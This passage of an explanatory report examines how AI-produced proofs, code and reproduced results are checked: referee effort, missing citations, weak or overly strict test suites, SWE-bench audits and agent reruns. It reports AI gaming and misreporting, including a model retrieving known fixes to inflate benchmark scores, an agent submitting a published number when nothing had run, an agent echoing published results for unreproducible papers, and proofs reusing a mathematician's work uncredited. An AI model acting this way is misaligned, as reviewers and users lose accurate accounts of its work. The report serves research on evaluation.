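A flawed proof can also take up time after the referee has found the flaw. One solution relied on a claim that its citations did not support. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. A referee of another solution estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite the argument properly.

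The referees met for two days. If they worked eight hours a day, they spent about 480 hours in total, or 12 per solution. Each wrote at most three or four reports, which comes to four to six hours per report, close to what journal reviewers say they spend. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took about 39 minutes and $12 to write a solution.

The 12 hours produced a fairly reliable verdict. The editors' summaries describe disagreements about how bad a failed proof was, but none about whether a solution should pass. The two NeurIPS committees, by contrast, disagreed about half of the accepted papers. Experts seem to agree more easily on whether a proof works than on whether a paper is good. These referees could also compare each solution with a human one, which a referee of a new result cannot do. Two of the rejected solutions tried to prove the opposite of the right answer, which is easy to notice when the answer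 is known.

### More correct proofs, the same refereeing

The third batch followed in October 2026, with longer problems and newer systems.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of the human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| AI systems | Open to anyone | 4 | 5 |
| Grading | Informal discussion | About 30 referees, two days | 30 referees, two days |
| Correct solutions from OpenAI's public model | No official score | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
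| Cost of running that model | Not applicable | $117 | $36 |

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October results because both the problems and the scoring changed. Running costs and grading time are still worth comparing. OpenAI's model became about three times cheaper to run on ten problems, while grading again took 30 experts two days. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. It is a harness, a program that calls AI models many times and has them check each other's work. Its run cost $1,888 (First Proof, 2026).

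In this batch, wrong proofs could receive negative scores, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a doubtful proof. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. GPT-6 Astra submitted an answer to all ten and solved seven. Siege gave the referees less to read, but the proofs it did submit were no more reliable than Astra's. Five proofs are too few to show whether that would hold in general. A system that could distinguish its correct proofs from its wrong ones would save experts a lot of time, even if it solved no additional problems.

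### Whether a correct proof is new and gives credit

A proof known to be correct may not be new, whether referees passed it or Lean checked it and someone confirmed the statement. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list of Paul Erdős. The model had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website tracking these problems, didn't know about. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts. Someone had to know the literature to catch the mistake, because the proofs were correct and checking them again would not have exposed it.

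By contrast, OpenAI's next set of ten results, in August 2026, was new and came with Lean proofs. Bloom called the results "big news". SiliconANGLE pointed out that mathematicians still had to check the formal statements and judge whether the results mattered. Readers also complained about attribution, which Lean doesn't check, because a proof can be valid without crediting the person who had the idea.

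In the second batch of First Proof, 17 solutions passed, and referees flagged at least 11 of them for missing or incorrect citations. The clearest example is a problem about Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. Richard Schwartz had published a proof of a closely related result in 2025, and wrote a variation on it for the test. Three systems solved the problem by adapting his proof. Two of them never cited him, although they reused his labels, and one followed his paper line by line in places. The third cited him, but only as background for a different part of the argument.

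All three solutions passed. The organisers had told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible proof lower than minor revisions, however bad its citations were. One of the referees was evidently Schwartz, who found it "pretty shocking" that a solution cited other work on the subject but not his. A referee who had never seen his paper could have checked every step of the proof without noticing the borrowing.

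First Proof reported that the leading models cited earlier work substantially better by October, but gaps remained. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Correctness and attribution need separate checks, and a system can be much better at one than the other.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, makes authors solely responsible for ensuring that what they publish is correct and their citations are complete, even when a machine wrote both. It says they should state in the paper if they can't establish where an idea came from. Giving authors this work is sensible, since they can at least ask the system what it read. But an author who doesn't know the field may be no more able than a referee to notice missing citations.

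### Whether it answers the question

A correct proof can also fail to solve the intended problem. One solution in the second batch proved a weaker theorem than the problem required. A referee can catch that by comparing the two statements, as with a misformalisation, but the check is harder when it takes judgment to decide what would answer the question.

Problem 9 was to find a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers in algebra, which is a description of each number as the count of some collection of objects, such as arrangements of a set. Mathematicians want such a description because it can explain why the numbers behave as they do. Three systems gave different descriptions, all correct. The referees found one of them simpler than the human authors' version but more contrived. They thought another was slightly unnatural because it paired two objects with no real connection. A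 program could confirm that all three descriptions give the right numbers, but deciding which of them explains anything takes someone who knows the subject.

Problem 3 shows what a reader can add to a correct proof. It concerns many independent events, each with the same probability p and its own weight, where the weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the events that happen have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p. ProofCouncil proved that this holds for certain fractions, including some that the referees thought were new, and found counterexamples for most values above 1/3. With a small change, its main tool becomes a case of a well-known conjecture about sums of numbers, but ProofCouncil did not make this connection in its solution. If it had, it could have used a published theorem to cover every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, as the human authors did.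 The referees saw the connection because they knew the conjecture.

### Verifying and digesting

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, argued in 2026 that AI will cause proofs to pile up faster than people can verify them, and verified proofs to pile up faster than mathematicians can absorb them. Absorbing a proof means working out which idea makes it succeed, how it relates to what people already know, and where else the idea might work.

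A release by OpenAI in October 2026 shows how quickly both backlogs can grow. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI published preprints on 372 open problems on a single day. It listed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

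That leaves about 216 results without a complete Lean proof. At First Proof's rate of 12 reviewer-hours per result, checking them would take around 2,600 hours. The real figure could be much higher, because First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages and its referees had a human proof to compare them with. Formal proof can shrink this first backlog, but it does much less for the second, because a person who has confirmed that a formal statement is right may still have no idea why the theorem is true.

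Prose doesn't guarantee understanding either. Referees described one flawless solution as following the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". In October, a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct. The Leiden Declaration suggests that mathematical organisations could require a human description of the central argument in any automated proof, so that someone would have to understand at least part of the proof before publication.

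A checked proof is arguably useful before anyone understands it. A mathematician who needs a theorem as one step in a larger argument can cite it without knowing how the proof works, as people have always done with results outside their own area. Counterexamples are useful even sooner. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed a topology problem to First Proof, wrote that he and his coauthors spent two or three hours trying to prove a property before they looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four AI systems found counterexamples to the statement in his problem. Having one of these earlier would have saved them those hours, even if they had no interest in how the system found it. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 78 are counterexamples.

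This argument is strongest when people only need to know whether a statement is true. Often they want the method, because the theorem is too narrow for their purpose. Digesting a proof can wait until someone needs its method, so an unread proof in a repository does little harm. Undigested proofs become a problem when several people need the same idea and each has to extract it alone. They are also a problem when authors submit them to a conference, because the committee has to read them whether or not anyone needs the result.

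### STOC makes authors explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because, as its committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools make it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and possibly many more without new rules.

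The main changes try to limit the number of papers and move some of the work back to authors:

- Each person can be an author of at most five submissions.
- Papers are public and carry their authors' names, so authors have a reputation to lose and reviewers can use AI tools without breaking confidentiality.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but they have to disclose substantive use and remain responsible for what they submit.
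- The committee can reject a paper without full review if its first 10 to 12 pages don't present the main ideas clearly.
- An author has to record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties.

The talk is the most unusual requirement. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author must appear in the recording and give the talk themselves, though AI can help with the slides. Authors can't use the talk to correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

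A good talk is evidence that the author understands the proof, but weaker evidence that the proof is correct, since Wiles could explain his flawed 1993 argument extremely well. The rule can also reject a correct and important theorem whose authors don't understand its proof. That is reasonable for a conference that exists partly so that people can discuss each other's work, but it would be a bad way to decide which theorems others may rely on.

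Despite the rules, STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in previous years and more than the committee had expected. That is nearly 17 papers for each of the 99 committee members, and more if each paper needs several reviews. Watching every talk once would take between 555 and 830 hours. The five-paper limit applies to each person, so the total can still grow if more people submit.

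Other conferences are still deciding what to do. Feige's *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) proposes sorting submissions into separate tracks. The organisers of FOCS, STOC's autumn counterpart, are asking researchers which of the conference's traditional purposes should remain a priority in 2027. The *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio) lists selecting the best papers and spreading understanding of results as separate options, so a researcher can choose one without the other.

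## Code that passes its tests

The invented paper's second claim is that the released program implements the weighting rule as described. Programmers usually check code with a test suite, a set of programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare its behaviour with the expected results. A suite often finishes in seconds, and whoever runs it doesn't have to read the code.

Passing a test suite establishes less than a Lean proof does. Lean's kernel checks that a theorem holds for every value of its variables, while a test suite only shows that the code met the test writer's standard of correctness on the inputs tested. The code can still fail on other inputs, and the standard can be wrong.

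### A scoring function that passes every test

Suppose the invented paper's accuracy figure comes from this Python function:

```python
def accuracy(predictions, labels):
    correct = 0
    total = 0
    for p, y in zip(predictions, labels):
        if p is None:
            continue
        total += 1
        if p == y:
            correct += 1
    return correct / total
```

It goes through the images one at a time, comparing the prediction `p` with the true label `y`. Its test suite has three tests, each of which raises an error if the function gives an unexpected answer:

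```python
assert accuracy(["cat", "dog"], ["cat", "dog"]) == 1.0
assert accuracy(["cat", "dog"], ["cat", "cat"]) == 0.5
assert accuracy(["dog"], ["cat"]) == 0.0
```

All three tests pass. But when the classifier crashes on an image, the prediction is `None`, Python's word for an absent value, and the function skips that image. Suppose the classifier crashes on 400 of 10,000 test images and labels 8,755 of the others correctly. The function divides 8,755 by 9,600 and reports 91.2%. Dividing by all 10,000 images gives 87.6%, below the baseline's 89.8%.

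Skipping the 400 images would be reasonable if the files were corrupt, no method could open them, and they were left out for every method. A programmer can't tell from the function alone whether that was the case.

### Measuring the strength of a test suite

The simplest measure is line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. The three tests run eight of the nine lines inside the function, so coverage is 89%. They never run the line `continue`, which is a hint that nobody has tested a failed prediction.

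A careless programmer might fill the gap by running the function on such a case and copying its answer into a new test:

```python
assert accuracy(["cat", None], ["cat", "dog"]) == 1.0
```

Coverage is now 100%, but the suite is worse than before. The correct answer is 0.5, so this test will fail when someone fixes the function.

Mutation testing measures whether a test suite detects faults. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing `==` with `!=`, and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. The `!=` mutant fails at once. A mutant without the two lines that skip failed predictions passes all three original tests, even though it would report 87.6% where the original reports 91.2%. Someone who knows what the score should mean has to decide which version is right. They also have to discard mutants that behave the same as the original, such as one that replaces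 `p == y` with `y == p`.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied both ideas to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, then proposes a change to the code, called a patch. The benchmark accepts the patch if it passes tests from the original project. The researchers had AI models write new tests for relevant lines of code that the original tests never ran. The models then produced plausible but wrong patches and wrote further tests to catch them.

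The stronger suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one task, the code had to send a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail with a numeric password. Code coverage would not have revealed the problem, because the test did run the faulty line.

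*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a gap in testing for missing data like the one in the accuracy function. In a task about a curve-fitting function, the test covered only the case where both coordinates have missing values, and a wrong patch passed it.

Some of the 2,184 rejections may be mistakes, since AI models wrote the new tests and judged which mutants were really wrong. Still, the number of gaps people find seems to depend on how hard they look. Ninety-three engineers did the checking that produced SWE-bench Verified. *UTBoost* (2025) then found 26 tasks with insufficient tests, and Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for about 250 tasks.

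### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One suite imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name fails before any test of behaviour runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a function for computing roots, but the tests come from a change that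 fixed three bugs.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which were ones its model struggled with. If the engineers judged those tasks correctly, the roughly 82 flawed ones mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated the rate at between 5% and 10%. Three experts had independently approved every task before the benchmark's release.

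OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one, judging 249 of them broken (34% of the benchmark). Many had tests that were too strict, but for 9.4% of the benchmark the reviewers' most common complaint was that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Before anyone could trust a score, the tests and task descriptions had to be checked, which took 1,430 individual reviews.

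*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how often tests that AI agents write reject correct patches or accept incorrect ones, using 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. Earlier benchmarks mostly checked that a test suite fails on the buggy program and passes on one known fix, which is little evidence that the suite would accept other correct fixes or reject wrong ones.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

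The maintainers who run a software project look at more than test results when they decide which patches to merge. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none ready to merge.

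Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original programmers took per task. These are rough estimates by people who did not maintain the projects.

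In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI patches and 47 human patches without knowing which were which. The projects had already merged all 47 human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, scores based on tests were still about 24 percentage points higher than scores based on the maintainers' decisions, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

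The choice of standard greatly affects estimates of what AI can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated about 50 minutes using the tests and 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others for bad style or ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first group shows that wrong code passed the tests. An ugly program that works is good enough for a researcher who needs a correct number, although it takes longer to compare with the paper.

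METR's agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. In a side check, the maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests and found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. That result looks much better than the one from OpenAI's audit, but 27 issues, not chosen at random, are too few to rule out an error rate of 16%.

Newer models still fall short of maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, turning their judgment into grading criteria. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, because tests that pass there can't detect the bug.

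In an example task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning message through a new function. It sent the first line of a long warning that way but wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. Both currently go to the same place, so users see no difference. If someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the message will be split. The maintainer's criteria caught this flaw, which no test of the program's current output could have caught.

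Each task's writers also test their own grading. They try to get a deliberately wrong solution to pass, then write a valid solution unlike the reference one to see whether it is wrongly rejected.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more essential criteria than the previous version and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a bug occurs in two places and the request mentions only one, the agent should fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the human-written code that the project had merged, and the benchmark's reviewers often found subtle errors in that code.

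Forty hours of preparation per task is practical only because the same criteria are used to grade many models. A reviewer who prepared that thoroughly for one paper would spend five to ten times as long as a typical journal review takes.

### When the tests become the target

Passing a test suite is weaker evidence of correctness if the author kept trying until something passed. Suppose a suite accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If an agent's first attempt is correct half the time, a program that passes has about a 95% chance of being correct. If the problem is much harder, so that each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, and the agent resubmits until one passes, the accepted program has only about a 17% chance of being correct with the same suite.

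Training a system against the tests can make this worse, because the system can learn which kinds of wrong program pass. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many attempts the system made and whether it had access to the tests or their results.

AI systems have also raised their scores without solving the problems. Many coding benchmarks use bugs that people have already fixed, so the answers exist in the project's history or on the web. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by the coding company Cursor of how Claude Opus 4.8 solved tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the known fix rather than deriving one. Its score dropped sharply after Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar exploits and countermeasures.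 Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, now scores runs that use such exploits as zero.

The retrieved fixes presumably work, since they are the projects' own. The test results were correct about the code, but people drew the wrong conclusion from them about the model's ability. Nobody could have discovered this from the patches and test results alone, so Cursor built another AI agent to examine the record of what the model did.

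Blocking the internet doesn't stop a model from using answers that were in its training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the name in training from the project's release notes.

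### Whether the code implements the method

For research code, a reviewer has to find out three different things:

| Question | How to find out | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | Start the program on the supplied data | Anyone with the right machine, or a script |
| Does it meet its tests? | Run the test suite | Anyone with the right machine, or a script |
| Does it implement the method in the paper? | Compare the paper with the code | Someone who understands the research |

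Checking the code against the paper takes understanding, because the paper always leaves out many of the code's details, and most of them don't matter. Suppose the invented paper says that the rule "normalises the weights" so that they add up to 1. The program could do this across the whole data set or within each small batch of images. If it does so within batches, the mislabelled images in a batch made up mostly of them will still get most of the weight, which defeats the purpose of the rule. A good programmer who didn't know what the weights were for might think both ways equally normal, and tests the same programmer wrote from the code would pass whichever one they chose.

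Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code from 72 papers, using reports by people who had tried to use or reproduce the work. One paper describes multiplying a signal by one learned number and adding another. The code first squeezes both numbers into the range between 0 and 1, so it cannot amplify the signal or shift it downwards. It runs without errors but implements a different method from the one the paper describes.

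In 55% of the real cases, the code does something different from what the paper describes. In the rest, either the code lacks a step from the paper or the paper omits an important part of the code. The collection leaves out ordinary bugs and trivial details, such as adding a tiny number to avoid division by zero. Deciding whether a detail is trivial takes some knowledge of the method.

AI models can do part of this work. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models the papers and their code, and the best found 46.7% of the real mismatches. Models released since then may find more, but the test includes only mismatches that people had already noticed and the researchers could confirm, so it probably leaves out subtler ones. *Dude* (2026), a system built for the same purpose, can label a match as "partial", for example when the code does something narrower than the paper describes. A person still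 has to decide whether the difference affects the paper's conclusions.

Good performance also doesn't show that code implements the method its paper describes. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark from Berkeley that deletes the code for the main contribution of each of 48 computer science papers and has AI agents write a replacement that works better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28. But a replacement can outperform the original by using a different method, and its results would then not be evidence for the method in the paper.

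### Proving a program correct

Formal verification removes one of the two limits on testing. The programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do, and proves that the program meets it for every input. A specification for the accuracy function could state that the result is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of labels. Nobody could prove that the faulty version meets this specification, because its result is wrong whenever a prediction is missing. Attempting the proof would also show that the function divides by zero when every prediction fails.

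The specification itself can still be wrong. If it divides by "the number of predictions that are not `None`", the faulty function meets it except when that number is zero. This is the software equivalent of a misformalised theorem. Keles argues that even a perfect prover would not supply the right theorems about a system, because people have to decide what counts as correct, and two people would rarely write the same tests for the same program.

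Proving software correct has also taken a lot of work. By one estimate, the proofs for seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years, compared with about 4 for the program itself. The verification burden is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it, which is about 5 for seL4. If an AI agent uses 100 tokens to write a program and 1,000 to prove it correct, the burden is 10.

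One proposal is that everyone who uses AI to prove programs correct should publish this ratio, along with how much it varies between tasks. Tokens are easier to compare than person-years because researchers can run the same model on both jobs. The ratio would help people decide where proofs are worth paying for. It may differ by a factor of ten to a hundred between kinds of software, but this is a guess, since existing benchmarks mostly haven't recorded the costs separately. A single number would also leave out the work of repairing proofs when the program changes, which matters for research code revised every week.

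The ratio leaves out the effort that matters most for a reviewer, which is reading the specification. For CLEVER, a collection of small programming problems in Lean, people spent about 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing it. A report of the verification burden would be more useful if it also included these times.

The invented paper could include proofs that its scoring function divides by the right number and that its code computes the weights in the formula. Both programs are short and have specifications that a reader could check quickly. The paper could not include a similar proof that the method reaches 91.2%, because that is a fact about one trained classifier and one set of images. Somebody has to run the program to check it.

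## Reported numbers that can be reproduced

The invented paper's third claim is that a classifier trained with the new rule labels 91.2% of a standard test set correctly. To check this, a sceptic can run the authors' code on the authors' data, write new code from the paper's description, or test the claim on data the authors never had. Each of these checks usually takes more work than the one before.

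Researchers don't agree on names for these checks. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* examined 49 papers, most of them from large reproducibility projects, and found a clear definition of "reproducibility" in only 23. Computational reproduction means running the original code on the original data to see whether it produces the reported numbers. Replication means testing the same claim again with an independent implementation or new data.

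| Check | What a match shows | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original code on the original data | The number came from this code and this data | Whether the code and data answer the question |
| Reimplement the method from its description | The result doesn't depend on a quirk of the original code | Faults in the data or the design |
| Replicate with new data | The result holds beyond the original data | Why it holds, and any fault that both studies share |

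A mismatch is harder to interpret further down the table. If a rerun gives 87%, something is wrong with the code, the data or the setup, but a study of new images may give 87% because the images are harder.

### What makes a rerun cheap

The authors of the invented paper could make a rerun almost effortless by supplying their data and a short script:

```bash
pip install -r requirements.txt
python train.py --data data/train --seed 7
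python evaluate.py --data data/test
```

The first line installs the software the paper used, in the exact versions listed in a file. The second trains the classifier with the seed set to 7, which makes the program draw the same "random" numbers and so shuffle the images in the same order every time. The third prints the accuracy. A reviewer types one command, waits for it to finish, and compares the printed accuracy with the one reported in the paper.

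Most papers come with less than this. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Data were available for 144 of them, and the researchers could obtain source data for another 38. They tested 143 of these 182 papers and reproduced 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, for example with an effect within 15% of the original. If the other 39 would have done equally well, people could precisely reproduce only about 16% of the whole sample.

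Researchers can reproduce results far more often when papers share their data and code. In a study from SCORE, a project in which 865 researchers tested published claims in the social and behavioural sciences, researchers precisely reproduced 77% of papers that shared both, but 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues checked 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code, and could reproduce more than 85% of the claims (*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, 2026).

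Even complete replication packages often fail to run at first. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) collected the data and code of 54 papers. Common obstacles were missing software packages, file paths that existed only on the author's computer, and functions that newer software no longer supports. In another case, a program crashed because the full path to its folder exceeded a 108-byte limit, and changing one setting fixed it. Such problems can each take up a reviewer's afternoon, even though they have nothing to do with the quality of the research.

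### Why two runs can give different numbers

A fixed random seed doesn't guarantee an identical result on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small units and combines their partial results. In some operations, the order in which it combines them depends on which unit finishes first, and this can change the answer because computers round after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the numbers the format can store near 100 million are 8 apart.

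Most of these differences are tiny, but training feeds the result of each step into the next. After thousands of steps, two runs with the same seed can produce classifiers that label some images differently. Programmers can force many operations to use a fixed order, though this usually makes them slower. A different GPU model or software version may still round differently.

The reviewer therefore has to decide how close is close enough. CORE-Bench, a set of tests in which AI agents rerun published code, uses a 95% prediction interval, as Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. This is the range in which one more run should land 95 times out of 100. If n runs have mean m and standard deviation s, and the results follow a bell curve, the interval is

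m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where t depends on the number of runs. Suppose three runs of the invented paper's code give 91.0%, 91.2% and 91.4%. Then s is 0.2 and t is 4.30, so the interval runs from about 90.2% to 92.2%. That is wider than the 1.4-point improvement the paper reports over the baseline. With ten runs and the same spread, t falls to 2.26 and the interval shrinks to about half a point either side, but the reviewer has paid for seven more training runs.

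A fixed seed can also hide how much results vary between seeds. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across seeds, the best of 20 seeds will on average be almost 0.4 points above a typical one. If authors publish only that seed, anyone can use it to reproduce the reported accuracy, but few people would get the same result with a seed of their own.

### Runs that cost too much to repeat

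Some results are deterministic but impractical to reproduce. Suppose a company trains a language model on 10,000 GPUs for 60 days, and a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent. Repeating the run would cost $28.8 million in GPU rental, even if a reviewer needs only ten minutes to start it and compare the results.

Studies of reproduction mostly leave out research that needs a lot of computing. The trial by Nadgir and colleagues, described below, included only papers needing less than 45 minutes of computing, so its findings apply to research that runs quickly.

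If the developers release the trained model, other people can repeat the evaluation without repeating the training. For the invented paper, that would take minutes and confirm that the released classifier labels 91.2% of the test images correctly. It would not confirm the other half of the claim, that the authors trained the classifier with their rule. Developers can also save the model's state at intervals during training. If the saved states divide the training into 100 equal stretches, a reviewer could repeat one of them for $288,000. That would test whether that stretch happened as described, but it would leave the other 99 unchecked.

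### AI agents can do most of the rerunning

AI has quickly reduced the work people have to do to rerun a paper's analysis. The original *CORE-Bench* (2024) drew 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, an agent receives the code, the data and a brief guide, and has to get the program running and report particular results. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the best score at that level in 2024 was 19%.

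By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could score 35.6% on 45 of the papers for $73 in model calls (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% for $87, or about $2 a paper (the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page). After people corrected several grading errors, CORE-Bench's maintainers declared the benchmark solved.

When agents began to score this well, faults in the test became easier to find. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that agents could answer by a shortcut, such as reading a number from a results file already in the folder. Their corrected version has 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them, and the next four each solved 97.4%.

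One failure in their logs shows why a reviewer should also check how an agent got its answer. The agent's data folder was empty because of broken links. The agent searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the links, and submitted one of those results. The grader rejected the answer only because it came from a different experiment in the same paper. If the agent had copied the right number, it would have matched perfectly even though nothing had run.

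Alizadeh and colleagues tested how access to the original paper affects an agent's attempt to reproduce its results. Their 221 tasks included ten that nobody could reproduce because data or code was missing, and they ran each task three times. Without the paper, Claude Code correctly reported the problem every time. With the paper in the folder, it did so only 63.3% of the time and otherwise tended to report the published number. Access to the paper slightly improved its results overall, so a user looking only at the total score would have kept providing it. When a rerun is meant as an independent check, it is safer to withhold the published results until the agent has finished.

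Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of tasks right but reproduced every tested result for only 78.0% of papers. The second figure is lower because there were about four tasks per paper, and a single wrong answer kept a paper from counting as fully reproduced.

### How much human time agents save

Two randomised experiments measured how AI affects people's performance on these checks. The earlier one, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), divided 288 researchers into 103 teams at events held in 2024. Each team had up to seven hours to reproduce results from a social-science article, look for coding errors and propose further analyses. A team of three could therefore spend up to 21 person-hours on an article.

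Teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, compared with 91% for teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant and 37% for teams that let ChatGPT lead with minimal oversight. The ChatGPT-led teams also took longer. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2024. Teams without AI also found significantly more major coding errors than those with an AI assistant, which is a more lasting concern.

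Nadgir and colleagues ran the later experiment with GPT-5.4 and Codex. Five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, in 25 sessions with the agent and 25 without. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long. Five of those sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did, so the true ratio is probably higher. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work once a person had started it.

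The five participants also wrote the study and knew when they had an agent, which may have affected their pace. More importantly, the experiment measured time and had no verified answers to check the results against. It also didn't include the task of finding coding errors, where AI assistance had seemed to do harm in 2024. Agents have clearly made it faster to get a number out of someone else's code, but it is uncertain whether people who no longer read that code still notice what is wrong with it.

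### An exact match on a flawed test set

Suppose a reviewer reruns a paper's script and gets 91.2% accuracy, exactly as reported. The script scores all 10,000 test images, and the classifier labels 9,120 correctly. But 2,000 of the test images are also in the training data, so the result may overstate the classifier's accuracy on new images.

The classifier correctly labels 1,960 (98%) of the 2,000 images it has seen before and 7,160 (89.5%) of the other 8,000. Its overall accuracy of 91.2% is therefore 1.7 points higher than its accuracy on unfamiliar images. The baseline may also have benefited from the duplicates, so a fair comparison would require scoring it again on the same 8,000 images.

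The computational reproduction correctly passed, because the number did come from this code and data. But nobody checked whether the test images were separate from the training images. Rerunning the script would not reveal the overlap, nor would writing a new implementation that used the same two sets of images.

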